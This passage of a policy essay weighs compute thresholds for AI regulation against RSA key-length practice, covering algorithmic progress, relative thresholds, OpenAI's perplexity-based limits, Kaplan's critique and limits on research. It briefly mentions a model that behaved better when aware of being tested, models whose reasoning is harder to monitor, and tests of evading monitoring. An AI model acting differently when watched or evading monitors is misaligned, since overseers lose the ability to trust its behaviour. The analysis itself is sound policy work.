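Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU counts this compute towards the training total, but Biden's executive order did not. Epoch AI knows of no rule that counts compute for the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI researchers largely credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

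Other improvements need no further training. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files, databases and other tools. Goemans (2026) calls such additions "non-model gains", a category that also includes inference and access to restricted assets, such as biological data or military hardware. Tests of the model alone may not reveal that it is dangerous when combined with such an asset.

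#### How much this matters

The difference that weakens the comparison with RSA most is that a compute threshold covers only part of what makes a model capable, and that part is shrinking. A cryptographer has to allow for one quantity, the total work of the best attack, and a longer key increases all of it. Epoch AI notes that if better pre-training methods were the only change, regulators could keep up by updating the threshold from time to time. They cannot easily do so when the stages of development are changing and nobody knows how they interact.

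The evidence on inference also provides the best defence of thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best results needed a lot of both. Larger models also gained more from extra inference compute on harder problems, the ones regulators have most reason to worry about. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the highest compute spending. If so, a threshold can still identify the models that deserve attention first. This argument is convincing for the leading models but much less so for a small model distilled from one of them, which has little training compute of its own but may still inherit a dangerous ability.

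### Public contests and private methods

For most of RSA's history, outsiders could follow progress in factoring because the RSA numbers were an open contest and teams published their methods and computing times.

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means roughly "Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP". Kaplan writes that they rarely share data on loss either. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stands, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve in December. Both disclosures were unusual, and they gave results without the methods behind them.

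Secrecy about training compute makes it harder to measure how quickly better algorithms erode a compute threshold. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company uses to train Claude. Estimates of algorithmic progress often rely on such outside estimates. If researchers overestimated the compute of recent models but were about right for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than the researchers calculated.

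A company can also hold an improvement back. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider an agreement among companies not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers could keep finding better methods without using them. Someone might then leak or steal the unused methods, or a company might use them all at once when it broke the agreement or when the limit was relaxed. A compute threshold used as a cap could have the same effect.

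Because factoring research is open, the precedent suggests that regulators will notice erosion sooner than they will. It also somewhat overstates how fast erosion spreads, because a published factoring method helps every attacker immediately, while a private training method helps only its owner until others copy it or find it for themselves.

The two fields also differ less than they used to. The warnings of December 2026 confirmed that some cryptographic discoveries are unpublished, and two of the companies that hold them are also leading AI developers. Public evidence about training efficiency therefore has the same limitation as a public factoring record, which shows that a key length was breakable by a given date but not how much earlier it became breakable.

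The European Commission can demand documents from AI companies, so it could learn about training methods that the public never sees, whereas cryptographers cannot order an eavesdropper to reveal a new attack. The Commission would still have to trust much of what it received. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on companies' self-reported compute figures, and that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them.

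### Old secrets and new models

When a key length fails, eavesdroppers can read messages they stored years ago, and the owner cannot go back and encrypt them with a longer key. Every key of that length is also at risk, including those that protect the most valuable secrets.

Erosion does less damage to a compute threshold than to an RSA key length, so the RSA precedent overstates the harm in this respect. Reviews of earlier models still stand, and the government can lower the threshold for later ones. The first models to fall below the threshold also tend to be imitations of older systems, while the largest new models remain above it.

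The largest models are not always the most capable, which makes compute thresholds less reassuring. According to Radar Digital, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is a fair reading, and if those models did use more, the American thresholds would still cover some of the company's best work.

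McCandlish nevertheless thinks that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. According to IT之家, he said that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than those of most competitors. An AI company has obvious reasons to advertise its efficiency but less reason to ask for rules that would cover more of its products.

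Open-weight models, whose parameters are published, are a partial exception to the claim that erosion affects only the future. Once a developer has released the parameters, no regulator can recall every copy. If the model was below the threshold, it may never have had a safety review. People can later improve it with methods such as better fine-tuning, better tools or longer reasoning. A model that was harmless at release could become dangerous years later, much as a stored message becomes readable when someone finds a better attack.

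An old model only partly resembles a stored message, because later methods can add only so much to the model, whereas decrypting the message exposes a secret that was always there. Ord also argues that rapid growth in inference would somewhat reduce the importance of open-weight models. If the best performance takes a great deal of computation for each answer, a user with a copy of the parameters still has to pay for that computation. This limits large-scale use more than it limits a single harmful task. Review before release is worth more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot change or withdraw open weights after release.

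### Difficulty depends on the method

Despite these differences, in both fields an amount of computation measures difficulty only relative to the best known method. A better attack would lower the 112-bit strength that NIST assigns to a 2,048-bit RSA key, even though the key would stay the same.

Developers have also learned to do more with 10^26 FLOP. In July 2024, Hooker observed that no AI model then in use met the criteria in Biden's executive order, which had set its main threshold at that level. By December 2026, Anthropic had released models that advanced the frontier with less compute than that.

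## What could keep a compute threshold useful as algorithms improve?

Governments can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, adjusting the compute count to reflect them, or measuring capability directly. All three require an estimate that nobody can yet make well. Adding a revenue test makes regulation depend less on the threshold, but the threshold still goes out of date. Tying it to the largest current training run makes it go out of date even faster than a fixed one. A cap on training compute has a further problem, because better algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous models on so few computers that they can't be monitored.

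### Lowering the number

The most direct way to keep a compute threshold useful is to lower it as the compute needed for a given capability falls. An official can do this case by case, or the law can set a schedule in advance.

The European Commission, which can act case by case, had not changed its compute threshold by July 27, 2026, almost two years after the AI Act came into force. In the three American states, only the legislature can change the threshold.

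Officials with discretion over the threshold can weigh new evidence, but they can also do nothing. Companies that a lower threshold would newly cover have a clear reason to oppose it, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary enough to support almost any position.

A law could lower the threshold on a schedule, so that it fell unless officials intervened instead of staying fixed until they acted. If the law divided a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by three every year, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If better methods had cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, that threshold would be 37 times too high, compared with 1,000 times for a fixed one. If the yearly factor had been only 1.57, as in Patel and Han's experiment with small models, the threshold would be seven times too low, and regulators would have to deal with many harmless models.

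NIST's expiry dates for key lengths are the closest practice in cryptography to a schedule for lowering compute thresholds. They work despite uncertain forecasts because replacing a key too early does most users little harm. Lowering a compute threshold too fast does much more harm, so a schedule for AI would need regular reviews that could stop further reductions.

A single adjustment to a threshold can lag well behind improvements in algorithms. Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The company called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, IT之家 reports. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the time takes about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. Even the lower threshold would be about three times too high to mark the same capability.

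### Correcting the compute count

A regulator could also keep the threshold fixed but apply it to effective compute instead of raw compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient training has become since a base year. If training is nine times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses a threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

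NIST's security strengths correct for better attacks in a similar way. This works because researchers publish most attacks, and a published attack works equally well for everyone.

Training methods are often secret, and their efficiency varies so widely, even within one company, that a single industry-wide correction would be badly wrong for many models. A separate correction for each developer would be more accurate, but each developer would have to reveal its methods and would have a reason to understate their efficiency.

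### Following the largest training run

A relative threshold is set at a fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, and it keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. Transformer favours a threshold that rises slowly for similar reasons. Regulators would test each new wave of models and raise the threshold if they found nothing dangerous. This approach makes sense for catching new dangers when they first appear.

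Older capabilities quickly fall below a relative threshold and are no longer reviewed. Suppose the largest run takes 10^26 FLOP and a worrying capability takes 10^25, which puts it right at the threshold. The largest run then grows fourfold a year, the historical rate Heim and Koessler cite, while better methods cut the compute needed for the capability by a factor of three each year.

| Year | Largest run | Threshold | Compute the capability needs | Threshold divided by need |
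|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,728 |

With a fixed threshold, the gap after three years would be only 27-fold. Transformer's article deliberately does not address what to do once dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models.

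A relative threshold can miss leading models too, because one developer's wasteful run would raise the threshold for everyone else. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would be exempt even though some of them set performance records. The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies usually keep secret.

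Raising a compute threshold has no real equivalent in cryptography, because it exempts more models, whereas raising a minimum key length makes new keys harder to break.

### Adding capability tests or money

Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold to select which models undergo capability tests. The tests protect developers from a badly chosen threshold, but they don't keep it useful as algorithms improve, because capable models trained with less compute than the threshold are never tested.

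Tests address the compute threshold's erosion only if they can bring in models it misses. Versions of SB 1047, California's earlier AI bill, also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. Transformer calls this clause "a bit of a fudge" but says such fudges are sometimes necessary in a fast-moving industry.

However, somebody has to test the smaller models to find out whether they are similar, which brings back much of the cost that a compute filter saves. A regulator could reduce that cost by starting with a cheap general test and reserving the expensive tests of dangerous abilities for models that score well on it. Cryptographers already combine calculation and testing in this way, using formulas to choose key lengths and factoring challenges to find out which lengths people can actually break.

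Tests also come later than a compute estimate, and *Certified Safe* offers a partial solution. Before training, a developer would give the regulator estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and could then measure those capabilities at intermediate stages. The proposal still uses a compute threshold to decide who enters the process, and it urges agencies and researchers to find a better filter before such a system starts.

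Versions of SB 1047 also included a developer's spending on training as a criterion. Spending is a poor remedy for algorithmic progress because both cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the cost of a capability. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, the cost of a given capability falls about 4.2-fold a year, so a fixed spending threshold would go out of date faster than a fixed compute threshold.

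A revenue threshold does not have this problem, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue is still large however efficiently it trains its models. The three states use revenue only to limit which developers have the heavier duties, but a law that covered every general-purpose model from a large developer would include the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. It would still miss a small company that copied one of them.

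Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. Transformer objects that user numbers and spending track performance less closely than compute does, and that many alternatives to compute can be measured only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

Revenue and user tests reduce reliance on the compute threshold, but they don't correct it for improvements in algorithms. The closest practice in cryptography is to set earlier deadlines for the most important systems to adopt new algorithms. This puts effort where a failure would do the most damage, but it doesn't make keys that use the old algorithms any safer.

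### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies limit capability itself, specifically "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

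Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure, as Pachocki had done a week earlier. Better pre-training methods would not weaken a limit on perplexity, because a model that reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute would still reach the limit. For this reason, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity much better than compute alone, though he or she was unsure it was the right measure for slowing AI.

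In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes a temporary cap. Developers would stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

The companies may not have long to agree. The transformative capabilities that Pachocki expects should appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about both companies' figures. Cotra and Denain estimate that the measure has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, OpenAI would take about two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.70.

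Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token.

For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second model seems closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is not hard to adjust for, and they seem to be right, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. The companies would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

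### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks to loss as the basis for a limit.

The main problem with a threshold based on loss is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's text would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at 0.902.

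Loss is also easy to game. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer could change how it finishes pre-training, or add a second training objective, to worsen the measured loss without worsening the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To look weaker on a broad index of capabilities, it would have to make a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to discover a lie.

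Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy. Kaplan's argument is more persuasive where a limit is binding, because companies would then have a strong reason to make their loss look worse. Factoring challenges have a similar weakness, since a team that can factor a modulus can keep that secret.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in how developers reward a model can teach it bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pre-training, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest.

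This evidence is weak because it comes from four models made by one company. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve as well.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and these evaluators could test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research, to leave time for safety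 tests.

Capability tests would handle improving algorithms better than a compute threshold, because they apply to a capable model however its developer built it. But developers can measure a model's full capability only after training it, and the tests are less objective than a count of operations. A regulator might still want a compute threshold to decide which companies must give evaluators access.

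That threshold would soon have to change if Kaplan is right about efficiency. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit its pace of research. He adds that compute would still matter a great deal because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

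### When a cap stops working

Lowering a compute cap may not be enough to keep it useful. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms would eventually make it possible to develop dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, where inspectors cannot enforce a cap at any level.

An A100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

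| Hardware, running for one year | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | enough after about 5 years | enough after about 2 years |
| 1 chip | enough after about 9 years | enough after about 4 years |

Newer chips would shorten these times. But many improvements help small training runs much less than large ones, so the figures for a single chip are probably too pessimistic. The figures for 100 chips are more worrying, because that many chips are fairly easy to hide.

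Developers could also split a training run across several small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them. Lower limits would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

Barnett thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, and doubts that governments would recognise the point of no return before passing it. He therefore advises them to prepare early by tracking chips and developing monitoring technology. His conclusion depends on progress continuing, and he does not claim to know when control would fail. But his argument is still a good reason not to rely on a cap that officials can only lower.

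Quantum computers pose a similar problem for RSA, but cryptographers can switch to a different algorithm. Governments have no comparable replacement for a cap on training, because controlling the use of finished models would be much harder.

### Restricting algorithmic research

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Ideally, these would cover only work that makes AI more capable in general, and leave safer and more specialised uses alone. Unlike lowering the threshold, such restrictions would slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less useful.

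One way to enforce limits on algorithmic research is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors see classified research. Even a state with no secret programme would find it hard to prove that it had none. Tracking people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and McCandlish expects them to take on more of it.

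A different approach is to restrict the compute that companies use for research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses should count. They want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply similarly. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave no exemption for safety research.

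Westover and Sheffield accept that any narrower boundary will be fuzzy. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let useful capabilities research through, and they treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This makes enforcement easier because officials can count chips more easily than ideas. But it leaves a gap if a researcher finds an important improvement with a few experiments that use little compute.

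Restrictions on research also threaten openness and scientific freedom. A method that makes training cheaper can help a hospital or a university as much as a company building a dangerous model. Researchers who are unsure whether the rules cover their work may abandon it or stop publishing. Outsiders would then find it harder to check companies' claims and to estimate how far a threshold had eroded. Secrecy could also leave the best methods with a few companies and governments. These harms are hard to justify for a threshold that only triggers reports and tests. They are easier to justify for a cap on models that could cause a catastrophe, if the restrictions are narrow and enforceable, but nobody has yet shown that they would be.

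Cryptography instead encouraged public attacks, starting with the prize that RSA's designers offered. Such attacks show users which keys to replace, and they can expose a weak design before anyone relies on it, as happened with HAWK. Publishing a better training method gives regulators a similar warning, but it also helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous model with less compute.

According to backslashN, Plan A, one of the plans for AI that try to keep this openness, assumes that researchers can safely publish better algorithms as long as governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP made backslashN doubt that publishing would remain safe for long. Openness in cryptography has limits too, as the unpublished discoveries of December 2026 show.
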